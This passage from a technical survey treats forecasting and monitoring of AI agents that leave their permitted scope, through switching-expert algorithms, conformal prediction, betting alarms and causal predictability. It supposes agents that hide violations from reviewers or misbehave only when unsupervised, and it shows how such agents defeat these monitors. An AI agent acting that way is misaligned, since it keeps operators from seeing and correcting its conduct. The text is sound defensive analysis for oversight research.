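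Li and Teng also assume in their finite-data results that training and test logs have the same length. They leave longer logs as an open problem, and the Transformers' failure at four times the training length shows that this problem arises in practice. Li and Teng suggest letting the network keep learning after deployment, guided by the minimum description length principle, and cite Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter's 2005 work on online prediction.

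### Committing to one model

The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the model that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded using that model. At each step, an MDL predictor uses the single best model instead of averaging over all of them. This is simpler, but the prediction guarantee is much weaker.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate agents, each of which leaves its scope exactly once, at a different episode from 1 to 1,000. Candidates that violate later have very slightly lower prior weights, and the true violation comes at episode 1,000. A predictor that follows the single most probable candidate expects a violation at episode 1 and raises an alarm. When no violation occurs, that candidate is ruled out, and the predictor switches to the one that violates at episode 2. It raises 999 false alarms in a row this way. A mixture over the same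 candidates gives the first episode a risk of about 0.1% and loses about 10 bits in total.

If every candidate is deterministic, each wrong prediction eliminates at least the candidate that made it. If the true candidate has prior weight w, at most 1/w candidates have a prior weight of w or more, so the single-model predictor makes fewer than 1/w errors, compared with at most log₂(1/w) for the mixture. At w = 2^(−20), these bounds are about a million errors and 20 errors.

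Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studies the universal version, which replaces Solomonoff's sum over all programs with the contribution of the single shortest one. The two quantities are extremely close for any log, but the forecasts from them can differ considerably. In deterministic computable environments, the forecasts from the shortest program converge to the truth. The probability of the code that occurs converges quickly to one, but the probability of the other code may take a long time to approach zero.

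This predictor can fail altogether in random environments. It assigns each log a value of 2^-k, where k is a whole number of bits, and its forecast is the ratio of two such values. The forecast can therefore be 1/8 or 1/16, but never 10%, however much data the predictor has seen. Hutter doesn't expect failures on sequences that occur in practice, and says modest further assumptions might be enough to prove good performance. Using probability distributions as the candidates avoids the restriction to powers of 2, but he left that form of MDL as an open problem.

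A network trained across many environments can implement an average over many candidate models with a single setting of its parameters, as the match with context tree weighting shows. It is therefore not a single-model predictor in Hutter's sense. The comparison with MDL fits better when a network learns one particular task.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) analyses training that adds a penalty for large parameters to the log loss. If the penalty has the right strength, the ratio between the total description length of the best network under this objective and the shortest possible length tends to 1 as the tasks become more complex. A ratio close to 1 still allows a large difference. If the shortest description has a million bits, an excess of 1% is 10,000 bits, far more than an operator could tolerate in a log of 1,000 episodes. The result also assumes that training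 finds the global optimum.

### Bayesian learning over a network's parameters

A learner could in principle average over all settings of its parameters instead of selecting one. In the LessWrong post *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives an error bound for such a learner using a limited form of Solomonoff induction. The learner predicts a label from an input, for example whether the agent will leave its scope on a given task.

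Bushnaq first restricts the mixture to programs that run within fixed limits on time and memory. The true environment may exceed those limits, so the bound is relative: the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any permitted program by at most the program's length in bits. He then replaces programs with settings of a network's parameters, under a prior spread evenly over a large cube of possible settings. A single point in the cube has no prior weight, so he takes a reference network and counts every setting whose log-probabilities differ from the reference network's by at most ε on all possible inputs. If these settings fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the cube, then over N inputs

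total log loss ≤ loss of the reference network + C + εN.

The proof treats the whole region as one candidate with prior weight 2^(−C). If C is 200, ε is 0.01 and there are 1,000 episodes, the learner's total loss is at most 210 bits higher than the reference network's.

Singular learning theory, the existing account of Bayesian learning in neural networks, assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Bushnaq's bound makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, so it still holds if an agent moves from office tasks to laboratory tasks halfway through the log. But it requires the settings in the region to agree with the reference network on every possible input, not just on average over the training inputs, which makes the region smaller and C larger. A change in the agent itself is harder to handle than a change in its tasks, because the reference network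 responds only to the current input and may predict the altered agent badly.

Nobody knows C for a realistic network. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, or more than a trillion bits. If C were that large, the bound would exceed the loss from always forecasting 1/2 unless the log had more than a trillion episodes. C should be smaller than that, because many settings of the parameters produce nearly the same forecasts. Bushnaq asks whether existing sampling methods could estimate it.

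He also asks whether averaging over network parameters is nearly equivalent to averaging over programs. He expects that a mixture over programs with enough time and memory can predict almost as well as one over networks, because a program can simulate a network. He thinks the converse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. He tried to prove it for Transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a general computer with limited resources, but failed because parameters that a simulated program doesn't need can still interfere with it. Both statements remain conjectures.

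The bound applies to a learner that updates its beliefs about all the parameters after every label. Standard training produces a single setting of the parameters. Its forecasts may differ from those of the full Bayesian average, and the theorem doesn't limit that difference. The learner may also incur most of the C bits right after the agent moves to unfamiliar tasks. If the operator freezes the parameters before then, the bound doesn't cover forecasts made after the freeze, because the proof requires the learner to keep updating.

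## Tracking an environment that switches between regimes

A learner that keeps updating can still adapt slowly, because old evidence counts as much as new. In the earlier mixture of a careful agent and a careless one, now with equal prior weights, the careful candidate's weight is about 2^89 times the careless one's after 500 episodes with 31 violations. If the agent then turns careless, each episode reduces this 89-bit lead by 0.26 bits on average, and the forecast takes about 340 episodes to pass the operator's 10% threshold, compared with about 120 for Laplace's rule.

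The mixture is slow because it assumes that one candidate is right for the whole log. *Prediction with expert advice* allows the best candidate to change. An expert is any rule that gives a forecast before each episode. In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij (2013) treat experts as black boxes that may learn from the log, and they assume nothing about how the data arise.

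The guarantee is therefore a regret bound. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the rival as a division of the log into segments, with one expert assigned to each segment and the experts' losses added up. This rival is hard to match because its segments and experts are chosen with hindsight, while the predictor has to find out when the changes happen and which expert to use after each one. The predictor's excess loss over this rival is its *switching regret*, a form of *dynamic regret*, which compares a predictor with a changing rival.

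### Fixed share

The standard algorithm for this problem is fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998) analysed in *Tracking the Best Expert*. It keeps one weight per expert, starting at 1/N for each of N experts, and its forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. After each episode, the algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability that the expert gave to the code that occurred, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Under log loss this step is Bayes' rule, as Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) note in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*. Before the next forecast, each expert gives up a small fraction α of its weight, which the algorithm divides equally among the other experts.

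Suppose the switching rate α is 1/1,000, the careful expert has a weight of 99%, and the careless expert has a weight of 1%. The forecast probability of a violation is 6.4%. If a violation occurs, Bayes' rule raises the careless expert's weight to 3.88%, and sharing then raises it to 3.97%.

Sharing matters much more during a long calm period, because it keeps the careless expert's weight at 1/1,000 or above. Without sharing, the weight would fall to 2^(−89). With sharing, the forecast passes 10% within about 30 episodes of the change at episode 501, given typical outcomes. If the agent never changes, sharing adds at most 1.4 bits to the total loss over 1,000 episodes.

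The minimum weight also limits the loss from a single surprise. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) points out that one poor forecast can cause a very large loss under log loss. An expert that gives a violation a probability of one in a billion loses 30 bits if the violation happens. Fixed share loses at most 12 bits, because the careless expert alone contributes a probability of at least 1/1,000 × 1/4.

### The price of each switch

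The cost of tracking changes follows from counting the possible schedules. There are N choices for the first expert and N − 1 for the expert after each of the k switches. The switches can fall on any k of the T − 1 boundaries between episodes, which gives C(T − 1, k) sets of dates. A mixture that weights all these schedules equally has a regret, relative to the best one, of at most

log₂ N + k log₂(N − 1) + log₂ C(T − 1, k) bits.

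With 16 experts, 1,000 episodes and 3 switches, there are about 9 trillion schedules and the bound is 43 bits: 4 for the first expert, 12 for its three successors and 27 for the dates of the switches. With 100 switches, the bound is about 860 bits. A forecaster who always answers 1/2 loses 1,000 bits. So even if the best schedule predicted every code perfectly, the guarantee with 100 switches would be only a little better than always answering 1/2, and beyond about 120 switches it would be worse.

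Fixed share comes close to this bound with 16 weights instead of 9 trillion. It is itself a mixture over schedules, with a prior that switches experts at random. Lecture notes from the University of Michigan (2013) write out the prior weight of a schedule with k switches:

(1/N) · (α/(N − 1))^k · (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k).

The regret is at most minus the logarithm of this weight, by the same argument as for Solomonoff's mixture. This bound is lowest when α equals the actual frequency of switches, k/(T − 1). With that α, the bound is 45 bits for 3 switches and 863 bits for 100.

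The operator has to choose α before seeing the log, and Koolen and de Rooij show that a wrong choice adds a penalty proportional to the log's length. If the operator sets α for 3 switches and the agent makes 100, the bound rises from 863 to about 1,240 bits. If the operator sets α for 100 switches and the agent makes 3, the bound rises from 45 to 177 bits. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, shows how to learn α from the log instead. This adds about 6 bits of loss over 1,000 episodes, the same as estimating the bias of a coin, but the memory required grows with the log.

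Changes with more structure take fewer bits to describe. Bousquet and Warmuth study the case where the best expert keeps returning from a small pool. In one of their simulations, three good experts out of 20,000 alternate over 1,400 trials, with six switches. Describing this sequence takes about 153 bits if each switch is a new choice among all 20,000 experts, but about 101 if the three are named once and each switch is a choice among them. Their algorithm returns some of the shared weight to experts that did well in the past, and in the simulation it recovered faster than fixed share whenever an earlier expert became best again. However, its proven bound is up to roughly twice the minimum number of bits. An agent that alternates between two known modes is thus easier to track than one that keeps acquiring new ones.

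Another special case is gradual drift, such as a slow rise in an agent's violation rate. The next expert is then probably a neighbour of the current one, and Koolen and de Rooij give a model that favours switches between neighbours.

### Guarantees for every interval

A forecaster can have low regret over a whole log and still forecast poorly in each part of it. In *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, Hazan and Seshadhri (2007) found that existing methods for minimising ordinary regret converge to the average of the solutions that are best at different times. In the running example this average is 5/32, which is wrong in every episode.

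*Efficient Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Lu and Hazan, 2022) defines *adaptive regret* as the largest regret over any interval of the run, which makes it a stricter measure than regret over the whole run. A bound on adaptive regret covers the 500 episodes after a change as well as the whole run, and the predictor doesn't need to know where the interval begins.

Hazan and Seshadhri's *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (2009) gives a fast algorithm with adaptive regret of order (log T)² for a class of losses that includes log loss. Hazan and Seshadhri also show that order log T is attainable and can't be improved, but their algorithm that attains it takes time per step that grows polynomially with T, rather than with log T as in the fast algorithm.

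The difference matters at realistic lengths such as T = 1,000, where the two orders are about 100 and 10, ignoring constants. Forecasting 5/32 throughout the last 500 episodes loses 21 bits more than forecasting the true 1/4, so a bound of 100 bits would not rule out that forecast.

Fixed share also has a loss bound for any interval, because every expert starts the interval with a weight of at least α/(N − 1). With two experts and α = 1/1,000, the algorithm loses at most about 11 bits more than the careless expert over the last 500 episodes, whatever happened before them.

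### Change that keeps pace with time

The number of switches is a poor measure of gradual change. An agent whose violation rate rises evenly from 1/16 to 1/4 over 1,000 episodes changes 999 times, but its total change is the same as that of an agent that makes the same rise in one jump. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) instead set a *variation budget*, a limit on the total amount by which the losses from decisions may change over a run. They identify when a decision-maker can achieve optimal average performance in the long run. They also calculate how much the changes worsen the best achievable regret, and call this effect the "price of non-stationarity".

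Average regret can't vanish if the total change grows in proportion to time. Suppose that before every episode a fair coin sets the agent's violation probability to 1/16 or 1/4. The log contains no information about the next toss, so the best forecast is always 5/32. A rival who knows each toss loses 0.05 bits less per episode on average, and further learning doesn't shrink this gap.

If the coin is tossed only once every 100 episodes, at known dates, a mixture of the two possibilities loses at most 1 bit per 100-episode block relative to the same rival, or 0.01 bits per episode. For the average loss per episode to approach zero, the blocks must keep getting longer, so the total change must grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If a developer updates an agent every week, each update changes its behaviour unpredictably, and the number of episodes per week stays the same, then more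 data of the same kind doesn't help the operator.

The budget can also account for where a change occurs. Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures*, give less weight to changes that are brief or affect only a small part of the possible decisions. For smooth, strongly convex costs, they prove matching upper and lower bounds on regret. Their results also show a curse of dimensionality.

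### Averaging over partitions

Fixed share needs a list of experts, and a list of 16 fixed probabilities can only approximate the rate of an agent that leaves its scope in 17.3% of episodes. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) notes that the original algorithm and many of its successors handle only finitely many experts, and extends the approach to infinitely many. Another solution is to start a new estimator after every possible change. The usual choice is the KT estimator, a close relative of Laplace's rule, which forecasts (k + ½)/(n + 1) after k ones in n episodes. Its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed probability by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits.

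A predictor can average over all ways of dividing the log into segments, with a new estimator in each. Frans Willems published such a method in 1996, but its running time grows as the square of the log's length. Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, reduce the time to order n log n and the memory to order log n by considering only divisions that result from repeated halving. If ρ is the estimator's probability for a stretch of the log, then

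PTW(whole) = ½ ρ(whole) + ½ PTW(first half) · PTW(second half).

The first term represents no change. The second allows a change at the midpoint and applies the same rule to each half, repeating until each segment is a single episode.

The bound on the extra loss from a change now depends on when the change occurs. In a tree of 1,024 places for the 1,000-episode log, a change at episode 513 falls on the midpoint, so its partition has a prior weight of 1/8. The loss is at most 14 bits more than that of a forecaster who knows the date and both probabilities, with 3 bits for the partition and 11 for the two estimators. A change at episode 501 requires eight successive splits and nine segments, which raises the bound to about 49 bits. The best single forecast for the whole log, 5/32, loses only 51 bits more than the informed forecaster, so for this moderate change the guarantee is barely better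 than ignoring it.

The bound is much more useful for larger or longer-lasting changes, since it grows only as (log n)² for each segment. Veness and colleagues tested their method on artificial binary data with random change points and probabilities. Averaged over 50 runs, it clearly outperformed the alternatives they tested when there were few segments.

### Networks trained on switching logs

Exact averaging is efficient only for a few assumptions about when changes occur. A developer can instead generate logs with any pattern of changes and train a network on them. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) tested how closely such networks match the exact predictors.

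Each of the researchers' logs had 256 binary codes, with a new random bias in each segment and nothing to mark the changes. The change dates followed one of four patterns: the halving rule of partition tree weighting, Willems's prior over all partitions, segments of fixed length, or segments of random length. The researchers trained five kinds of network, including LSTMs and Transformers, from 10 random starting points each. They then compared each network's log loss on 10,000 new logs with that of a forecaster who knew every change date and bias.

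When tested on the switching pattern they were trained on, the best networks of each kind nearly matched the exact predictor, except that the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on the halving pattern. With Willems's prior, every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly from every starting point. With fixed-length segments, the networks learned when the changes occur and did as well as an estimator that is reset at each change. For random-length segments there was no exact predictor to compare with, but the networks trained on them outperformed Willems's method, which assumes a different pattern.

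Genewein and colleagues then took the networks trained on the halving pattern or Willems's prior and tested them on segments of random length. The networks trained on Willems's prior again performed much like his exact method. Those trained on the halving pattern did slightly better than exact partition tree weighting, and the ones that had matched it most closely in training tended to be the least robust. A network that reproduces the ideal predictor for its training data also reproduces that predictor's errors when changes come at different times than in training.

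The same problem appeared on longer logs. On a log of 512 codes with no changes, an LSTM trained on the halving pattern had its largest losses around steps 128 and 384. Step 128 is the midpoint of a training log and the step where a change is most likely in training. All the networks did worse on logs of up to 4,096 codes, though the LSTMs remained reasonably accurate.

Genewein and colleagues say that they can offer no formal guarantees, although many of the exact algorithms have them. They also say that it is speculative to extend their findings beyond segments of independent coin flips.

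Fixed share can supply part of the missing guarantee, because its experts can be any predictors, including trained networks. Suppose an operator runs fixed share on two experts, the network and partition tree weighting, with α set for a single switch. Over 1,000 episodes, the total loss is at most about 12 bits more than if the operator had used the network until the best possible time to switch and partition tree weighting after that. The operator doesn't need to know when the network stops being reliable.

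### When every expert is wrong

Low regret guarantees good forecasts only if some of the experts forecast well. Suppose that from episode 501 the agent leaves its scope exactly when a task involves a payment, and that a random half of the tasks do. If the 16 experts are fixed probabilities, the best of them for the remaining 500 episodes forecasts 1/2 and loses 500 bits. Fixed share, tuned for one switch, has a regret of at most 19 bits. Its forecasts over those episodes are still no better than coin flips, although a rule that checked for payments would have predicted every violation.

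The loss bound grows slowly with the number of experts. With a million experts instead of 16, the bound for 3 switches rises from 43 to 107 bits. But the algorithm must then compute a million forecasts before each episode, and the list must still contain a rule that describes the new behaviour. If an AI agent acquires a behaviour that nobody anticipated, such as hiding its violations in a subtask that no expert examines, reallocating weight among the existing experts can't produce a good forecast.

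This failure doesn't show up in the regret, but it partly shows up in the log loss. In the payment example, the loss rises from about 0.34 bits per episode before the change to 1 bit after, so an operator monitoring it would soon see that something had changed. But the loss would rise just as much if the agent had started leaving its scope at random in half of all episodes, and in that case no better expert would exist.

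## Adaptive conformal prediction and long-run coverage

When no available expert describes the agent well, an operator can still ask for a set of possible outcomes for each episode that contains the true one in, say, 90% of episodes. This is a weaker requirement than an accurate probability. The share of episodes in which the set contains the true outcome is the *coverage*. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, turns any predictor's forecasts into such sets.

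### Calibrating the sets

Suppose a neural network forecasts the probability of a violation before each episode. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*. The operator sets aside some episodes that the network never saw in training and scores each one. A common score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the code that occurred, so a high score marks a bad forecast. Nine calibration episodes might have the scores

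0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.70.

The agent stayed within its scope in the first eight episodes and left it in the ninth, after the network had forecast a 30% chance of leaving. With n scores ranked from smallest to largest and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For α = 0.1 and n = 9, the rank is 9, so the cut-off is the largest score, 0.70. The set for the next episode therefore contains every code to which the network gives a probability of at least 30%. A forecast of 12% produces the set {0}, and a forecast of 35% produces {0, 1}.

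The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the ten episodes is equally probable. The tenth score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set misses only if that score is the largest, which happens with probability 1/10. This argument does not depend on the quality of the network. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores give valid coverage, although the sets are then useless.

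Coverage is an average over all episodes, so it can be high even when the prediction sets miss rare events. If an agent leaves its scope in 1/16 of episodes, always predicting the set {0} gives 93.75% coverage but misses every violation. The operator can instead calibrate on past violations alone, so that the set includes 1 in at least 90% of future violations that resemble them. This requires at least nine recorded violations. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and every set must include 1.

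### Coverage after a change

A change in the agent breaks exchangeability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the resulting loss. They give calibration episode i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and use the weights when choosing the cut-off. For any process that generates the data,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (sum of wᵢdᵢ)/(1 + sum of wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if episode i and the new episode swapped places. It is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero. If the episodes are independent, dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ², where δ is the same distance measured between the distributions of episode i and the new episode.

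For a log that contains only codes, the move from 1/16 to 1/4 gives δ = 3/16, so dᵢ is at most 0.34. With 500 equally weighted episodes from before the change, the bound guarantees only 56% coverage at episode 501. If the network always forecasts 1/16, the set is {0} and the actual coverage is 75%.

Giving older episodes less weight helps the operator recover. If each episode has 0.99 times the weight of the next, the loss k episodes after a change of any size is at most 0.99^k. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 episodes and 5 after 300. For an agent that drifts evenly from 1/16 to 1/4 over 1,000 episodes, the loss is at most 3.75 points. But the cut-off then depends on roughly the last 100 episodes, which makes it less stable.

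Barber and colleagues tested this weighting on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9%, so the order of the data accounted for the shortfall.

The bound adds to the miss rate instead of multiplying it, so an operator who wants a miss rate of 0.1% and loses one percentage point of coverage gets 1.1%, eleven times as many misses as intended. If the new episode comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

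### Adjusting the level after every episode

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, control the average miss rate over time instead of the probability of a miss in each episode. Their method keeps a working level αₜ, builds the set for episode t with αₜ in place of α, and then updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 (the value used in their experiments), a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which tends to make later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

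The proof is short. If the level is below 0, the set contains everything and can't miss, so the level rises. If the level is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. No step is as large as γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ · (αT − number of misses), with t = T.

The left side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size. Dividing by γT gives

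|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.1, the miss rate differs from 10% by at most 0.181 after 1,000 episodes and 0.0018 after 100,000. The bound is this large because it also covers runs with too few misses. The same proof shows that the number of misses can exceed 10% of the episodes by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, or 21, however long the run.

The bound doesn't require realizability or prior weight on the true environment. A tiny network with random parameters satisfies it as well as the best available model. Putnam's environment, which computes each forecast and does the opposite, can't violate it either, because the set {0, 1} contains every code.

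Adaptation can still be slow. Suppose the network always forecasts 1/16 and a fixed calibration set of 500 episodes contains 31 violations, or 6.2%. The prediction set is {0} when the level is between 0.062 and 1, and {0, 1} when the level is below 0.062. During the first 500 episodes of deployment, violations are rarer than the target rate, so the level climbs from 0.1 to about 0.195. After the change, the level typically takes 177 episodes to fall to 0.062, and the sets miss about 44 violations in that time. If the calm period had lasted 5,000 episodes, the level would have been close to 1, and the sets would have missed about 310 violations over a delay of about 1,250 episodes.

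A larger γ shortens the delay but makes the level fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès recommend a larger γ where the environment changes faster, but an operator may not know in advance how fast it will change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still describes most existing approaches as slow to adapt.

The method does better when the outcome is a number and the prediction set is an interval that can widen gradually. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the version with a fixed level failed.

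### Sets that contain everything or nothing

In the running example, once the level has fallen, the set is {0} in about 40% of episodes and {0, 1} in the rest. A quarter of the {0} sets miss the outcome, which gives the target rate of 10%. But the network's forecast never varies, so the sets don't identify the riskier episodes. An operator who supervises whenever the set contains 1 loses 0.16 units per episode, compared with 0.1 for supervising every episode.

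A predictor can meet a 90% coverage target without looking at any data by outputting the full set in 90% of episodes and the empty set in the other 10%. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call this "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline. Its coverage is exactly 90% after every ten episodes, which is closer to the target than the adaptive method's bound requires.

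One reply is to require low regret as well as coverage. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a loss that penalises an interval for falling short of the outcome and for being wider than necessary. The trivial predictor's regret then grows in proportion to the length of the run, even on some simple data. The paper's algorithm also bounds adaptive regret, keeping regret to order √k on every stretch of k steps.

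Bastani and colleagues instead require correct coverage separately for each cut-off the predictor uses and for each group of inputs that the operator names, such as tasks involving payments. This rules out the trivial predictor that mixes full and empty sets, because full sets cover 100% of outcomes and empty sets cover 0%. Their method's coverage error is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes with a given cut-off and group. That is about 10 percentage points for 100 episodes and 1 point for 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the data in response to earlier sets. But the operator has to name the groups beforehand, so a new kind of violation may make up only a small share of each group.

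### The cost of a strict limit on misses

Tighter control of the miss rate isn't always better. Suppose a forecaster knows the environment and each of its prediction sets has exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The number of misses still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9 over 1,000 episodes and 95 over 100,000. The adaptive method with a constant step keeps the total number of misses within a fixed distance of 10% of the number of episodes, so it has to enlarge the sets after a few unlucky misses and shrink them after a lucky stretch, even if the agent never changes.

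Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine when this correction substantially reduces accuracy. They require the average miss rate to approach its target at least as fast as T^(−β) on every possible log. Up to β = 1/2, a method can meet this requirement and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data, up to constant factors. Above 1/2, the number of episodes in which the method's hits and misses differ from those of an ideal forecaster must grow like T^β. The constant-step method has β = 1, so this number grows in proportion to the length of the run.

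Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a limit on misses that the predictor may never exceed. With α = 0.1, it allows at most one miss by episode 10, two by episode 20 and so on, so the first nine sets must contain every possible outcome. Liu proves that even a predictor that knows the environment perfectly must use larger sets than the ideal ones to stay within the limit, and that the total excess size keeps growing as the run gets longer.

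Liu notes that the budget doesn't guarantee coverage over recent episodes. If the sets have missed 31 violations by episode 500, the predictor has 19 misses left. It could keep giving {0} for about 127 episodes after the change, and miss about 32 more violations, before using up the budget.

### Alarms based on betting

An operator can test whether the assumptions behind a forecast still hold, instead of adjusting the sets. *WATCH* (2025), which proposes a way to monitor deployed AI systems, describes such a test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The wealth then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 can therefore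 check after every episode and keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 1%.

Bets can also test a particular forecast. Suppose the network always forecasts a 1/16 chance of a violation, and the bettor suspects the chance is 1/4. The bettor's wealth quadruples after each violation and falls by a fifth after each clean episode, which is a fair bet if the forecast is right. If the agent is careless from the start, the wealth typically reaches 100 after 26 episodes. But if the agent becomes careless only at episode 501, the wealth has shrunk to about 2^(−89) by then, and the alarm comes about 370 episodes later.

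Dividing the initial stake among 1,000 bettors, each starting at a different episode, reduces the delay to about 64 episodes, with about 16 violations. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that uses a similar mixture of restarts and keeps the limit on false alarms.

A limit on false alarms does not guarantee how many failures an alarm will detect. *CURA* (2026) tests alarms for computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its ordinary interface. With false alarms limited to 10% of successful runs, the actual false-alarm rate on new runs averaged 5.6%, and the alarm caught 41% of failures. Raising the limit to 20% increased the share of failures caught to 56%.

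On real data, a detector may also raise alarms all the time. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that one class of detectors raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs on deployed forecasting systems, at every threshold tested. Changing the detector doesn't help if the data never satisfied the assumption being tested. In that study, the automatic response to the alarms caused the harm, and none of the methods the paper discusses limits the harm from responding to a wrong alarm.

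### Unseen outcomes and the critical episode

The adaptive method requires feedback after every episode on whether the set missed, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. A reviewer must therefore check every one of the agent's episodes, including those that nobody supervised. If the sets are always {0} or {0, 1} and the reviewer notices only half of the violations, a recorded miss rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 20%. An agent that hides its violations also raises the working level, which keeps the sets at {0}.

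Complete records don't solve the problem with the earlier agent, which leaves its scope whenever it is unsupervised. If the operator supervises whenever the prediction set contains 1, every {0} set misses, because the agent is then unsupervised and leaves its scope. The adaptive method responds by giving {0, 1} in about 90% of episodes. Its coverage converges to the target, but the operator loses 0.19 units per episode, the same as with Laplace's rule.

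A correct long-run miss rate, like a bound on total error, doesn't determine when the misses occur. Over 100,000 episodes, a 10% rate allows about 10,000 misses, and one of them may come in the only episode where a violation does irreversible damage. A much lower target doesn't rule this out. With α and α₁ at 0.001 and γ still at 0.005, a single miss at the initial level makes the method output {0, 1} for about the next 800 episodes, but that miss may already have come in the episode where the damage is irreversible.

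*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) says that coverage can't be guaranteed at each step when the data can be arbitrary, unless the prediction set contains every possible outcome. The long-run coverage guarantee doesn't help an operator identify which episode is critical, and an operator who already knows can supervise that episode without a forecast.

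## Predicting an AI agent's decisions in a new environment

An operator may need a forecast before any log from the new environment exists, for example when deciding whether to let a supervised agent work alone. The operator could infer the agent's goals and beliefs and use them to predict what it would do, instead of extrapolating from past codes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much this approach can prove. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that such explanations can help predict behaviour whatever goes on inside the agent's head. For example, saying that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

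### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* gives each variable a rule that computes its value from other variables and from hidden random factors. An *intervention* sets a variable to a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Setting a variable is different from observing it. For example, if reviewers prefer to supervise difficult tasks, the unsupervised episodes in the log contain mostly easy tasks, so they don't show how the agent would perform if supervision ended for every task.

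Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model that includes the agent's decision, the information available to the agent, and a utility between 0 and 1, such as the agent's training reward. They assume the agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility under this model. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment, though it may be wrong about every other environment.

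The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the agent's internal model or the true causal rules. The data must include every decision in every kind of circumstance. For example, if an agent has never left its scope, the observer doesn't know what utility it would have gained by leaving.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best under any internal model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the same single decision is best under every such model. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the observer can rule out every unsafe decision.

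The paper's first theorem covers an intervention that fixes some variables at z. For each decision d and circumstances c, let

- u(d) be the average utility observed when both c and z held,
- q(d) be the share of observations in which both held, and
- r(d) be the share in which z did not hold.

The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

u(d)·q(d) / (q(d) + r(d)) > (u(d*)·q(d*) + r(d*)) / (q(d*) + r(d*)).

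The left side is the lowest expected utility that any model consistent with the data can give to d, and the right side is the highest that any such model can give to d*. In cases where z already held, the intervention changes nothing, so the data determine the result. In the remaining cases, nobody has observed what would have happened under z, so the left side counts them all as failures and the right side counts them all as successes. The share r also appears in the denominators because fixing z might bring those cases into circumstances c.

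If utility is either 0 or 1 and the forecast doesn't depend on particular circumstances, the condition simplifies to

P(z and success, under d) + P(z and failure, under d*) > 1.

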